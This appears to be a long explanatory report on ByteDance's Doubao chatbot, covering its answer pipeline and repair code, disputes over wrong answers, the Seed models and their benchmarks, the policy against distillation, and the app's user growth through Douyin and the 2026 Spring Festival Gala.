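The model works from the text if she types, while the voice model works directly from the sound if she calls. The software adds the earlier messages of the conversation and the standing instructions on tone, then determines whether the model can answer from its training alone. Refund rules differ between airlines and change often, so a search makes sense here. The software removes any web pages it does not accept as sources from the results and gives the model passages from the rest along with the question.

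The model then writes its answer, which the user reads or hears. Other programs can check the text, before or while it appears, for problems such as a miscalculated refund or content that Chinese law forbids.

When Doubao acts for the user, it adds a confirmation step. In June 2026 ByteDance began testing taxi bookings with some users in Beijing and Hangzhou, according to DoNews' *豆包灰测打车背后* (2026). The user describes the trip in a sentence. The model identifies the start, destination, number of passengers and preferred type of car, and the ride-hailing company Caocao supplies a route and an estimated price. The booking goes ahead only after the user has checked the details and confirmed, so the passenger can catch a wrong address first. The woman with the plane ticket has no such protection, because she acts on the answer outside the app.

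### The repairs around the model

ByteDance's engineers reportedly built some of these checks because the model kept making the same mistakes. EarlyTerms gives two examples from "Making Doubao". The model was bad at arithmetic, so engineers wrote code to correct its output. It also gave out wrong phone numbers, so they drew up a blacklist of sources. These details are third-hand and don't include when the fixes were made or how well they worked. But both fixes are ordinary engineering, so the account is easy to believe.

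A language model gets arithmetic wrong because it writes digits the same way it writes words, by predicting what is likely to come next. Its training text contains "7 × 8 = 56" many times but may never include 4,827 × 396. The model's answer to the second problem may have the right length and the right last digit and still be wrong. A few lines of code give the correct answer, 1,911,492, every time. The code can replace the model's figure afterwards, as EarlyTerms describes, or do the calculation before the model writes its answer.

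But the code has to detect when a calculation is needed, and it needs the right numbers. If an airline keeps 30 per cent of a 1,200 yuan fare and the model uses 5 per cent instead, the program will correctly calculate 5 per cent of the fare as 60 yuan. The user will then expect a refund of 1,140 yuan and get 840.

Phone numbers are a different problem because they can't be calculated, and a single wrong digit makes a number useless. A model that answers from memory may produce a number that only looks right. A number copied from a web page is only as reliable as the page, and fraudsters have long put false service numbers online. A blacklist blocks only pages already found to be bad, so it misses new false pages and honest pages with outdated numbers. ByteDance could instead accept numbers only from companies' official websites, which would be safer, but Doubao would then often have no number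 for a small restaurant or repair shop.

Such repairs are much faster than a new training run, which may also introduce other faults. An engineer can block a bad source in minutes. These repairs don't make the model better at anything else, and they work best when someone can find the right answer without the model, as with multiplication, and when the same mistake affects many people.

Two errors from 2026 show where a blacklist would fail. In May, users who searched Doubao for Li Yuanhong, an early president of the Republic of China, got a doctored picture of the actor Fan Wei. The two men look alike, and the picture had spread widely online, according to DoNews, so blocking one website would not have removed it. Xiaodou made the other error soon after 凤凰网's reviewer had connected it to his Feishu account. It reminded him that a video project still lacked five high-priority images, which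 impressed him at first because he had never mentioned the project. But he had already finished it. Xiaodou had apparently read the reviewer's own document correctly, but nobody had updated that document.

### Wrong answers that led to disputes

DoNews reported on 21 May 2026 that a man had sued Doubao's operator, Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology, after the app understated the fee for refunding a plane ticket. Doubao had told him the fee was 5 per cent, but it was higher, and he lost 600 yuan. He had Doubao write his legal complaint. The report doesn't mention a ruling, and its headline presents the story as the man's own account.

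Five per cent is one of the standard refund fees for Chinese train tickets, so the model may have mixed up trains and planes. This is a guess, but misapplying a real rule would be a typical error, and a real rule sounds more convincing than an invented one.

According to the same report, "Doubao" promised to compensate the man and then did not pay. It is unclear whether an employee or the chatbot made the promise, and the difference could matter a great deal in court. A promise from customer service is a statement by the company. If the chatbot made it, the operator can argue that nobody at the company agreed to pay, and that the man could have looked up the airline's terms. He can answer that the company offers the app to the public as a source of such information, in a tone that encourages people to rely on it. The sum is small, but with hundreds of millions of users ByteDance could not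 easily accept liability for every wrong answer.

The other dispute began in May 2026, when a story spread that parents had followed Doubao's advice and given their infant only 60 millilitres of milk per feed. On 28 May, Doubao's operators denied that the app had recommended this for a one-month-old. They said its reply had included a daily total and advice to see a doctor, and that social media accounts had exaggerated the case.

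The daily total matters because 60 millilitres per feed comes to 480 a day over eight feeds and 720 over twelve. If the operators' account is right, the answer contained the information needed to notice that the baby was getting too little. But that account comes from one party, and DoNews' summary does not include the conversation. A tired parent may also remember only one number from a complete answer, and neither a calculator nor a blacklist can prevent that.

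## The models and the research division behind the app

Seed, ByteDance's research division, trains the models behind the app. The app's engineers had to correct the arithmetic and phone numbers these models produced. Seed calls the models Seed1.5 or Seed2.0 in its papers, while Volcano Engine sells the same generations to businesses as Doubao 1.5 or 2.0. The models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026, but in December 2026 ByteDance still described itself as clearly behind the best American laboratories.

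### Seed's separation from the app team

In 2023 Zhu Wenjia was responsible for both the models and much of the app. 邓 and 张 (2026) write in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* that Seed has been a separate unit since its founding and that its head reports directly to ByteDance's top management. But the separation can't have meant much in daily work at first, because Zhu held both posts.

ByteDance also brought in researchers from outside. In August 2024 it hired Zhou Chang from Alibaba, where he had worked on the Qwen models. Zhou took over image and video generation in July 2025, when Yang Jianchao stepped back for family reasons, according to DoNews' *豆包大模型*, a running list of headlines. Wu Yonghui came from Google DeepMind in February 2025 and now heads Seed. The South China Morning Post mentioned pressure from DeepSeek in its headline on his appointment. By December 2026 Zhu Wenjia was responsible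 for post-training, the stage in which a model already trained on a large amount of text learns to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

Early in 2025 ByteDance also set up Seed Edge, a group for long-term research. It exempted the group from its usual targets and performance reviews, which are poorly suited to research that may take a year to show results.

Other companies were hiring from Seed at the same time. DoNews reported in April 2026 that more than 70 people had left within about a year, 30 of them for AI infrastructure jobs at Tencent. Jornal 24 Horas' *ByteDance prepara agente de IA para competir com Meta, OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) puts Seed at about a thousand researchers and engineers, so the loss was around 7 per cent. That is not a high rate for a technology company, but it does not show how senior the people were. The departure of the 30 who went to Tencent probably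 hurt Seed most, because few engineers know how to keep a very large training run going and these took their knowledge to a direct rival.

In August 2026 Wu's division, Seed, reorganised the team that builds its main models. Until then the text, code and vision groups had each kept their own data and post-training staff. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) names the four new departments as Pretrain Data, Horizon RL, Product Posttrain-Work and Product Posttrain-Chat. Seed remains separate from the app team, but the last two departments are dedicated to products. Work handles business applications and agents for products such as Doubao, and Chat handles consumer conversation. All four departments report to Wu, according to 钛媒体's *豆包死磕“10万亿”* (2026).

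### From Yunque to Doubao 1.5

Grace's own manager had a poor opinion of that prototype, which suggests that Yunque, the model behind both the prototype and the first version of the app, was not yet competitive.

ByteDance was good at running large computing clusters while its chatbot was still weak. In 2023 it built MegaScale, a system for training models on more than ten thousand chips at once. Chips in such a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so engineers measure the share of the theoretical computing power that does useful work. MegaScale reached about 55 per cent, at least 1.3 times the figure for the main open-source system at the time, according to Zhu Wenjia in a speech reprinted in 财联社's *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (2026).

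On 15 May 2024 ByteDance presented a family of models under the Doubao name, which replaced Yunque. The launch became known mainly for its low prices. On 30 December ByteDance announced that a new version, Doubao-pro-1215, had gained 32 per cent in overall ability and fully matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. Such overall scores depend on which tests a company includes. Even by ByteDance's account, it took more than seven months to match GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in the same week as the Doubao family.

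OpenAI had meanwhile moved on to models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Zhu admitted in his speech that the leading American laboratories had recognised the method's value by the second half of 2024. Seed spent much of the next year catching up.

Doubao 1.5 Pro followed on 22 January 2025. Xiao reports in *ByteDance launches Doubao-1.5 Pro, maintains positive gross margins despite low pricing* that the model beat GPT-4 on selected tests, while DoNews gives it a better overall score than GPT-4o. The main technical change was a sparse mixture-of-experts design.

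In an ordinary, "dense" model, every token passes through the whole network. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many smaller networks, called "experts". For each token, a small router scores every expert, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. The experts specialise during training in whatever way reduces the model's errors, which rarely corresponds to subjects such as law or cookery.

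ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes a reasoning model from April 2025 with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), of which 20 billion are active for any one token. By the usual rule of thumb of two calculations per active parameter, the model needs about 40 billion calculations per token, instead of the 400 billion it would need if every parameter were active. It still has to keep all 200 billion parameters in memory, so activating only some of them reduces computation more than memory use.

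The paper describes a model related to Doubao 1.5 Pro, not the app's own model. Seed reused training questions, example answers and ratings from 1.5 Pro to build this related model. ByteDance told the press that 1.5 Pro was also a mixture of experts and that, by the company's own figures, it performed as well as dense models with seven times as many active parameters, compared with a usual factor of three. Seed later built a separate system, MegaScale-MoE, for training mixture-of-experts models in production. Doubao has therefore very likely run on such models since early 2025.

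### How Seed taught a model to reason

Seed1.5-Thinking learned largely by trial and error. The model attempted a problem several times, a program checked the answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. This method needs problems whose answers a program can check, so Seed collected about 100,000 in science and mathematics, more than 80 per cent of them mathematical. It added programming tasks and 22 kinds of puzzle, such as Sudoku and mazes.

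Seed's first checker sometimes rejected correct answers written differently from the answer key, such as 2^19 where the key gave 524288. This would have penalised the model for correct work, so Seed trained a second checker to reason before deciding. On 456 difficult cases that people had marked by hand, the second checker was 99.3 per cent accurate, compared with 82.7 per cent for the first.

The finished model scored 86.7 on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, and 77.3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Seed reports that the model did much better than DeepSeek's R1 in mathematics, and that users' positive feedback was 8 per cent higher than for R1 on tasks such as writing and conversation. The model scored lower than OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a harder mathematics test that Seed wrote. Seed's other results are easier to believe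 because it published this unfavourable one.

### Doubao 2.0, 2.1 and the missing 2.2

Version 1.8, which handled images and agent tasks better, came out in December 2025, and version 2.0 followed in February 2026. Seed made 2.0 in three sizes, Pro, Lite and Mini, and put Pro into the Doubao app, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch*. Seed writes that a substantial share of users' questions contain pictures, so improvements in reading images, charts and scanned documents mattered for the app.

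ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) compares Pro with the strongest foreign models of the time. The results varied enormously with the kind of task:

| Test | What it measures | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 High | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 98.3 | 99.0 | 91.3 | 95.0 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Competitive programming | 3020 | 3148 | 1701 | 2726 |
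| MultiChallenge | Following instructions over several turns | 68.3 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| MRCR v2 | Finding details in very long texts | 54.0 | 89.4 | 56.2 | 79.7 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 36.0 | 36.8 | 48.6 | 72.1 |
| FactScore | Accuracy of facts in longer answers | 71.2 | 91.9 | 91.1 | 92.6 |

The FactScore result is the most troubling for a public chatbot, because almost everyone asks Doubao for facts and few people ask it to solve competition mathematics. About 29 out of 100 facts in Seed2.0 Pro's longer answers failed the check, against eight for GPT-5.2. Seed describes the model's resistance to inventing facts as "competitive", which is too generous given that gap. The gap also helps explain why the app needed blacklists and other repairs.

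Seed also overstates Pro's performance on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Its commentary says Pro leads, but its own table has Pro at 57.7 and GPT-5.2 at 63.3. In the same document, Seed does acknowledge "considerable gaps" with Claude in coding and a clear deficit against Gemini in rarer knowledge.

Some of Pro's progress doesn't show in international rankings, but Doubao users who want a chatty companion will notice it sooner than a few extra points on a science test. Seed tested the model on 912 Chinese instructions covering things such as format, length and manner of speaking. Pro scored 75.26 per cent overall, only 2.37 points more than version 1.8, but it gained 15.16 points on tone. It had become better at sarcasm and at the mixture of coldness and affection familiar from Japanese comics.

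ByteDance released Doubao 2.1 on 23 June 2026, mainly emphasizing coding and agents. 谷 (2026), in *豆包2.1 Pro跨越“质变点”，火山引擎推动AI生产落地*, reports that 2.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Pro, a test in which models work on problems in real software, but does not give the margin. Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's strongest model by then. In a demonstration, 2.1 Pro worked for almost 18 hours on part of a chip design, going through nine rounds of revision and completing the simulations and tests. This would be impressive, though companies choose which demonstrations to show.

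An outside ranking was much less favourable. In early August 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Seed 2.1 Pro 21st, according to 高 (2026), in *赌注十万亿*. Kimi K3 from the start-up Moonshot was second, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 fourth, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 seventh and DeepSeek V4 Flash eighth. Such a list can include several versions of one company's model, so fewer than 20 companies may have been ahead of ByteDance. Still, four of the models ahead were Chinese, and ByteDance had far more money than the start-ups among their makers.

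ByteDance reportedly planned to release Doubao 2.2 in August 2026, but it had not appeared by 7 December, according to 钛媒体. ByteDance upgraded 2.1 Pro in September, and Volcano Engine offers a model that it promised to update two to four times a month, so users may have had improvements without a new version number. Competitors also released new versions, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.4, so the gap between them and Doubao may well have widened.

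### Why ByteDance refuses to distil

Many people at ByteDance attribute the low ranking to the company's refusal to distil other companies' models. In distillation, developers put many questions to a strong model and train their own model on its answers. If the strong model also displays its reasoning, the new one can learn the steps too. This saves much of the time and computing a company would need to find a good method itself.

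Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, rejected the use of distillation to improve the company's AI models at a meeting of the Seed team in July 2026. Two employees described the meeting to The Information, an American technology publication, according to DoNews' *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力* (2026). Zhang told the team that ByteDance should be willing to sacrifice some short-term gains for longer-term goals, but did not say what those goals were. Employees said Seed had long argued over distillation, and that the argument intensified whenever a Chinese competitor released a strong open model.

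ByteDance relies on checks as well as its researchers' discipline. *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会* (吕, 2026) reports that Seed watches for unusual use of other companies' models and filters the data it takes from open ones. On 6 August, chief executive Liang Rubo told all employees that the company would accept being behind for a while. He denied that outside pressure had forced the policy on it.

Accounts differ on how closely ByteDance followed the policy. A person close to Seed told 高 that the company banned GPT-generated text from its training data as early as April 2023. An executive at another large Chinese company said ByteDance distilled at first and later decided against it. The December 2023 article on "Project Seed" also described ByteDance using OpenAI's technology to build its own model. The ban may have taken time to work, or teams may have followed different rules.

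According to *Seed1.5-Thinking*, Seed looked for errors in its answer keys by having state-of-the-art reasoning models solve the problems, then having human experts check the doubtful cases. If some of those models belonged to competitors, they helped to clean the training data without supplying the answers that Seed's model learned to imitate. Most people would not call that distillation, but it would mean that a model developed in-house still relied partly on other companies' models.

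### Zhu Wenjia's defence and its weak points

Zhu Wenjia gave the fullest public defence of the policy at a ByteDance scholarship ceremony on 3 December 2026, and Seed published the text on its official account. He conceded that distillation would be the easiest way to release a strong model within months. His first objection was that distillation will become less useful, because future models will do more of their thinking in internal numbers that people cannot read, leaving outsiders fewer reasoning steps to copy.

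His more important objection was that distillation makes it hard for researchers to learn from their own results. Suppose Seed changes how it selects text for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. It then adds a few trillion tokens of distilled data in post-training, and the model's scores jump. Nobody can tell whether the new text selection helped, did nothing or did harm, because the distilled data hides its effect. A team that repeats this for several generations ends up with good models but little idea of how to make a model better than the one it distilled from.

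This argument is sound but incomplete, because Seed could avoid part of the problem by testing the base model before adding any distilled data. It could also use distillation in one product line and keep a separate research line without it. That would require more people and chips, and managers might find it hard to keep funding the slower research line.

高 argues less convincingly that distilled models suffer "model collapse", a loss of rare knowledge in models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text. A 2024 study in *Nature* did find this effect. But Zhu himself estimates, from industry guesses, that at least half of the leading laboratories' pretraining data is AI-generated, and these laboratories have the best models in the world. Such text can evidently be useful if a company selects it well, and ByteDance's policy allows it to use text from its own models.

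Seed's inventions give Zhu some support. In late 2024 its researchers proposed Hyper-Connections, which widen the main channel that carries information between a model's layers. Zhu reports that a mixture-of-experts model learned 1.8 times as fast with them. DeepSeek developed the idea further and used the result in its V4 model. Seed Edge's Ouro models of October 2025 pass information through the same layers several times, which lets a small model do more computation without becoming larger. A team that mostly copied would probably not have produced either. But DeepSeek ranked above Seed with a model that contained an improved version of Seed's idea, so originality alone did not make ByteDance's models better.

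Seed's refusal to distill other companies' models may well explain part of its gap with other Chinese companies. A shortage of advanced chips cannot be the main reason, since DeepSeek and Moonshot face the same American export controls with less money. Anthropic has accused both of them, along with MiniMax and Alibaba, of distilling its models. Anthropic is a competitor with an interest in the accusation, but it fits what ByteDance's employees say. Still, Seed had already adopted its ban when it reported better results than DeepSeek's R1 in April 2025. The policy slows progress but does not make parity impossible, and Seed's many projects in video, voice, robotics and biology may have slowed it as much by dividing its attention.

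### The plan for 10 trillion parameters

ByteDance's alternative to distillation is a much larger model. On 7 August 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Seed was training one with up to 10 trillion parameters. 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026) summarises the report. Kimi K3, the largest model a Chinese company had released, has 2.8 trillion. People in the industry estimate that Anthropic's Mythos 5 has about 8 trillion, but Anthropic does not publish the figure.

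The reported size is less certain than the headlines suggested, because ByteDance will settle the final size only at a later stage. The Chinese outlet LatePost had described a model with more than 5 trillion parameters as still under discussion. Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times's report, according to Bada (2026), in *ByteDance prépare un modèle géant pour rattraper Anthropic*. In his December speech, Zhu confirmed only that the next base model would be larger.

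Pretraining usually takes three to six months. If it had just begun in early August, it would end between November and February, and post-training would follow. The lack of a release by early December therefore does not indicate that the run failed, although a run of this size can fail in many ways.

Zhu argues for larger models because small ones do well on everyday tasks but reach their limit on unusual ones. A large model can also learn facts that appear only a few times in its training text, and version 2.0 was weakest on those. But Seed would need far more good text to make use of the extra parameters. Zhu cites an industry estimate that the leading laboratories use nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies. To get 100 trillion good synthetic tokens, he said, a company might have to generate 1,000 trillion and discard nine-tenths of them.

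Such a model would be awkward to run in a free app. At one byte per parameter, 10 trillion parameters take up 10,000 gigabytes of memory, 50 times as much as Seed1.5-Thinking would need. ByteDance would more likely reserve it for difficult work and use its answers to train smaller models for Doubao. That would also be distillation, but from ByteDance's own model.

### Zhang Yiming's estimate

In November 2026 Zhang Yiming told Seed's staff that ByteDance could compete with Anthropic and OpenAI but would not catch up until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Bloomberg reported this from unnamed people familiar with the meeting, according to 杨 (2026) in *张一鸣：字节有能力与 Anthropic 和 OpenAI 竞争，但追平前沿最早要到 2029 年*. Jornal 24 Horas gives the estimate as "up to three years", which is more optimistic than what Zhang reportedly said.

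Zhang blamed the data. He described Seed's pretraining sets as several orders of magnitude smaller than the leaders', while Zhu said they were several times smaller. Two orders of magnitude below 200 trillion tokens would be 2 trillion, which seems much too little for a company that trains models of this size. Zhang may have meant only certain kinds of valuable text, or he may have exaggerated to make his point.

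The founder's date deserves similar caution. He was asking researchers to be patient while competitors overtook them, and a distant deadline makes current setbacks easier to accept. The date also depends on how fast OpenAI and Anthropic move, which ByteDance can't control. Still, he would have named an earlier year if he had wanted to impress people.

### A leading app without the leading model

Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that Doubao became China's largest AI app without the best model. QuestMobile counted more monthly users for Doubao in the first half of the year than for Qwen and DeepSeek combined, although both competitors' language models placed higher in the August ranking. The September figures show no sign that the ranking drove Doubao's users away.

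Seed2.0 Pro was not the best model, but it was close to the best foreign models at following instructions and strong at reading images. Both matter more to ordinary users than software engineering does. ByteDance was also stronger in other media. In August 2026, Liang Rubo described Seedance, its video model, as state of the art. The company's vast stock of videos gave it an advantage in video that it lacked in text. Someone making a short clip in Doubao may have been using one of the best video models available.

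The claim is weaker for early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 drew a huge audience and its app passed Doubao. Chinese users did respond to a better model when it was much better and widely discussed. Doubao's later lead suggests that its models had become good enough for most everyday questions, and that further gains on difficult tests then attracted few new users.

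## How Doubao gained its users

Doubao grew from a reported 2 million monthly users in December 2023 to 419 million in September 2026. ByteDance reached these users mainly through Douyin, paid advertising, China's biggest television show, and pictures and videos that people made with Doubao and shared.

### The figures from 2024 to 2026

Aicpb put Doubao at 51 million monthly users in autumn 2024, as Jiang reported, compared with 12.5 million for Baidu's Wenxiaoyan (formerly Ernie Bot) and 10 million for Moonshot's Kimi. QuestMobile estimated 157 million for August 2025, up 6.6 per cent in a month, according to Chow in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China’s most popular AI app*. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) reports 227 million for December, and *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026) gives QuestMobile's estimates for September 2026.

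Doubao passed 100 million daily users before the end of 2025, according to several sources cited by the Chinese outlet 36Kr and reported in KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead*. Fortune (2026) gives the same number for the New Year holiday in February 2026. In September, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) relayed a figure of more than 200 million from LatePost.

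| Date | Doubao's users | Competitors' users, by the same count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 26 million monthly | | ByteDance |
| Autumn 2024 | 51 million monthly | Wenxiaoyan 12.5 million, Kimi 10 million | Aicpb, in Jiang |
| November 2024 | About 60 million monthly | | Aicpb |
| January to March 2025 | 110 million monthly | DeepSeek 190 million | QuestMobile, in aiproem |
| August 2025 | 157 million monthly | DeepSeek 143 million | QuestMobile |
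| December 2025 | 227 million monthly | | Caixin |
| February 2026 | 100 million daily | | Fortune |
| March 2026 | 345 million monthly | Qwen 166 million, DeepSeek 127 million | QuestMobile |
| September 2026 | 419 million monthly | Qwen 158 million, DeepSeek 123 million | QuestMobile, in 杨 |
| September 2026 | Over 200 million daily | | LatePost, in TechNode |
| 30 September 2026 | 181 million daily | Qwen 29 million | QuestMobile, in 杨 |

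Between August 2025 and March 2026, Doubao grew from 157 million to 345 million monthly users. This was an average of about 12 per cent a month, enough to double the number roughly every six months. Growth then slowed to an average of a little over 3 per cent a month, and Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September. At that rate, another doubling would take almost two years.

The two figures for daily users in September differ by at least 19 million. QuestMobile's covers only the app on a single day, while LatePost's may be a peak or include people who use Doubao on computers. By either figure, Doubao had far more daily users than in the winter.

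### From Douyin to Doubao

Doubao gains users most directly through advertisements in the Douyin feed. A viewer might see a clip of Doubao identifying a plant from a photo, then tap the link and install the app. Doubao also gains users more slowly through its presence inside Douyin. ByteDance put the assistant into Douyin's direct messages and into a sidebar next to videos, according to *Doubao Integrated Into Douyin Ecosystem*, a page from Sacra, a research firm for investors. Someone watching a cooking video might ask the assistant what to use instead of cream. After a few useful answers, they can easily go on to install the full app for voice calls or homework.

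Caixin reports that ByteDance brings users to its AI products more cheaply and in greater numbers than its rivals can. Competitors pay ByteDance to advertise on Douyin, but when ByteDance promotes Doubao there, it gives up only what it could have earned by selling the same slot. A button in the sidebar may not displace an advertisement. ByteDance also knows which videos people watch, so it could show Doubao's homework function to parents and its picture tools to people who post clips.

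People also spend more time in ByteDance's apps than in Tencent's. In August 2026 ByteDance's apps accounted for 41.8 per cent of the time spent in China's 50 most-used apps, and Tencent's for 28.6 per cent, according to QuestMobile data cited by the bank Nomura and reported by 凤凰网. Li Liang, a vice president of Douyin Group, objected that the calculation leaves out smaller apps and computers, and that 41.8 per cent is not dominance. ByteDance's share of all screen time may well be lower, but time in the biggest phone apps is the most valuable kind for a company that wants people to install a phone app.

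Sacra credits Doubao's 157 million monthly users to the integration with Douyin, which it says spares people a separate download. This seems to confuse two groups of users, because QuestMobile's 157 million figure is for the standalone app and would exclude people who ask Doubao questions only inside Douyin.

Douyin's large audience did not guarantee users for Doubao, however. Douyin already had hundreds of millions of users when Doubao still had far fewer. Doubao reached 26 million users by May 2024, before ByteDance began testing the buttons inside Douyin late that year, so its early growth must have come from advertisements, app stores and word of mouth.

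Doubao was reaching the mass market early on, judging by its downloads. Fortune (2024) cites estimates by the data firm Sensor Tower that Doubao had passed Ernie Bot in downloads by the end of 2023 and had almost 9 million downloads on Apple's iOS in the year to April 2024. A month later, ByteDance reported over 100 million downloads in total. Even if the two companies counted differently, the great majority must have come from other devices, presumably Android phones, which are cheaper on average.

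### Bought advertising and shared pictures

Outside its own apps, ByteDance has to pay for promotion, such as a place at the top of an app store's search results. It seems to have spent less on this than its main competitors. According to Caixin, Tencent's Yuanbao, Ant Group's health assistant Afu and Alibaba's Qwen had the highest advertising spending among AI apps in 2025, ahead of Doubao. A ByteDance insider told 36Kr that no other ByteDance product had reached 100 million daily users with so little marketing.

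The insider had a reason to flatter the product, and the comparison may not include the value of the slots Doubao received on Douyin. Rankings of advertising spending have a similar weakness, since outsiders can't see what one part of a company charges another. Doubao probably cost more to promote than these sources suggest.

Even heavy advertising did not secure lasting growth for Yuanbao. Its ad spending rose from February 2025 and had reached almost 6 billion yuan by July, according to data from the tracking firm AppGrowing published in KrASIA. The app briefly topped China's free download chart. A year later it had fewer than 100 million monthly users, according to *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026).

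Doubao's users also promoted it. In 2025 a photo feature called the "three-frame collage" spread online and helped bring in millions of downloads a day. When someone posts a collage, other people ask how to make one, and some of them install Doubao to do it. Douyin is well suited to this because it shows popular posts to strangers, while a post in a messaging app mostly reaches people who know each other.

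Such a fashion spreads as people see others' posts and join in, but usually not for long. In an invented example, 1,000 people post a collage, and every two posts lead one new person to make one. The first 1,000 people bring in 500, who bring in 250, and so on, until about 2,000 people have taken part and the fashion ends. ByteDance then needs a new effect. If each post led more than one new person to take part, the number would keep growing until hardly anyone was left to join.

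Most of those downloads cannot have produced lasting new users. At two million downloads a day, Doubao would have gained 60 million users in a month, but it gained about 17.5 million a month between August and December 2025, if Caixin's December figure is comparable with QuestMobile's for August. Either the peak was brief or many people deleted the app after making their collage.

### How DeepSeek overtook Doubao and fell back

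DeepSeek had no app like Douyin to promote it, but its R1 model made news around the world when it came out in January 2025. 李 counted 18.9 million devices with the DeepSeek app that month, 88.3 million in February and more than 100 million in March. Doubao, which had been in the app stores for well over a year, was on 48.2 million devices in January.

李 concludes that AI technology is still unsettled, and that a start-up with a breakthrough can wipe out its competitors' commercial gains. The speed of DeepSeek's rise supports the first claim. But Doubao, though it lost its lead, kept growing, to 59.1 million devices in February and 74.1 million in March, a gain of 54 per cent in two months. Many of DeepSeek's users were probably trying a chatbot for the first time, and some people who had become curious about AI evidently tried Doubao as well.

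Doubao overtook DeepSeek between the first quarter of 2025 and August, according to QuestMobile. It gained 47 million monthly users to reach 157 million, while DeepSeek lost 47 million and fell to 143 million.

Some people very likely switched from DeepSeek to Doubao, but the number could be well below 47 million and can't be worked out from the totals. Many people had both apps, so someone who stopped opening DeepSeek may already have been in Doubao's count. Others may have moved to Yuanbao or Qwen, or given up chatbots, while Doubao found new users through Douyin.

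DeepSeek had published R1 for anyone to use, and Tencent added the model to Yuanbao in February 2025. ByteDance had a strong reasoning model of its own by April. People who had come to DeepSeek for better answers could now get similar ones in apps that did more. Caixin attributes Doubao's lead in retention to features such as AI video, voice and support for Chinese dialects. Dialect support matters because many older people are not comfortable speaking standard Mandarin.

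DeepSeek nevertheless kept its remaining users engaged without a large company's apps to support it. In September 2026 its average user spent 136.7 minutes in the app, about four minutes more than Doubao's, according to QuestMobile data in 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). Since June, time per user had risen 9.5 per cent at DeepSeek and fallen 7.8 per cent at Doubao. Doubao had added many users over the summer, and any who opened it only occasionally would have lowered its average.

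### The Spring Festival Gala of February 2026

The Spring Festival Gala is a variety show that Chinese state television broadcasts on Lunar New Year's Eve. The 2026 show, on 16 February, had reached 677 million viewers by midnight, according to China Daily's *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views* (2026). Companies compete fiercely to be its technology partner, a role Douyin had in 2019 and 2021. Caixin reports that ByteDance spent 1 billion yuan to make Volcano Engine the exclusive AI cloud partner for 2026.

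ByteDance announced Doubao's part in the show six days beforehand. Caixin's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026) describes cash gifts and more than 100,000 prizes, including Unitree robots and the use of a Mercedes. The robots and cars had voice assistants that ran on Doubao models, so they also advertised Doubao. Dao Insights' *ByteDance turns Spring Festival Gala into AI showcase with Doubao surge* reports that on-screen cues directed viewers to Doubao during the broadcast. To take part, viewers had to give the assistant a task on their phones. Those who had never used a chatbot could learn how in a minute, often with relatives beside them to help.

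ByteDance reported that Doubao handled more than 1.9 billion AI queries during the Spring Festival Gala, according to National Technology News' *ByteDance’s Doubao tops Lunar New Year AI race*. Caixin's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026) uses the broader term "interactions", which Dao Insights says range from tapping a prompt to generating a reply. The total averages 2.8 per viewer, or 19 per user if 100 million people opened Doubao that evening. Few people type 19 questions during a variety show, so a large share must have been taps.

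Doubao's competitors gave away more money. Baidu began with 500 million yuan on 26 January, followed by Tencent with 1 billion for Yuanbao on 1 February and Alibaba with 3 billion for Qwen from 6 February. Qwen topped Apple's download chart in China the next day and was still ahead of Doubao on 10 February. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the holiday giveaways led to so many orders that they caused chaos at some takeaway shops. It also cites QuestMobile's estimate that more than 73.5 million people used Qwen on 7 February.

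The data firms disagree widely about those weeks. In a Reuters report, Pan and Goh cite Aicpb figures in which Qwen had 22 million daily users on 21 February, after the smallest drop of the three main apps. If QuestMobile's 73.5 million was right, Qwen had lost 70 per cent of its daily users in two weeks, which hardly fits with Aicpb's claim that its drop was the smallest. Aicpb also estimated that the holiday had roughly quadrupled Doubao's daily users since early February. According to 36Kr, Doubao already had 100 million daily users in December. Four times that would be nearly as many people as used it in all of September, so Aicpb must have started from a much lower number.

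Aicpb expected both Doubao and Yuanbao to have trouble keeping their holiday users, and it was right about Yuanbao. 杜 and 罗 use a count by the research firm Xsignal, which is higher than QuestMobile's because it includes website visitors. By that count, however, Doubao stayed at around 500 million monthly users from March on and reached 528 million in June, nearly 60 per cent more than in January. Alibaba's Qwen jumped from 72 million in January to 322 million in February, fell to between 170 and 190 million when the giveaways ended, and passed 200 million again in June, almost three times its January figure.

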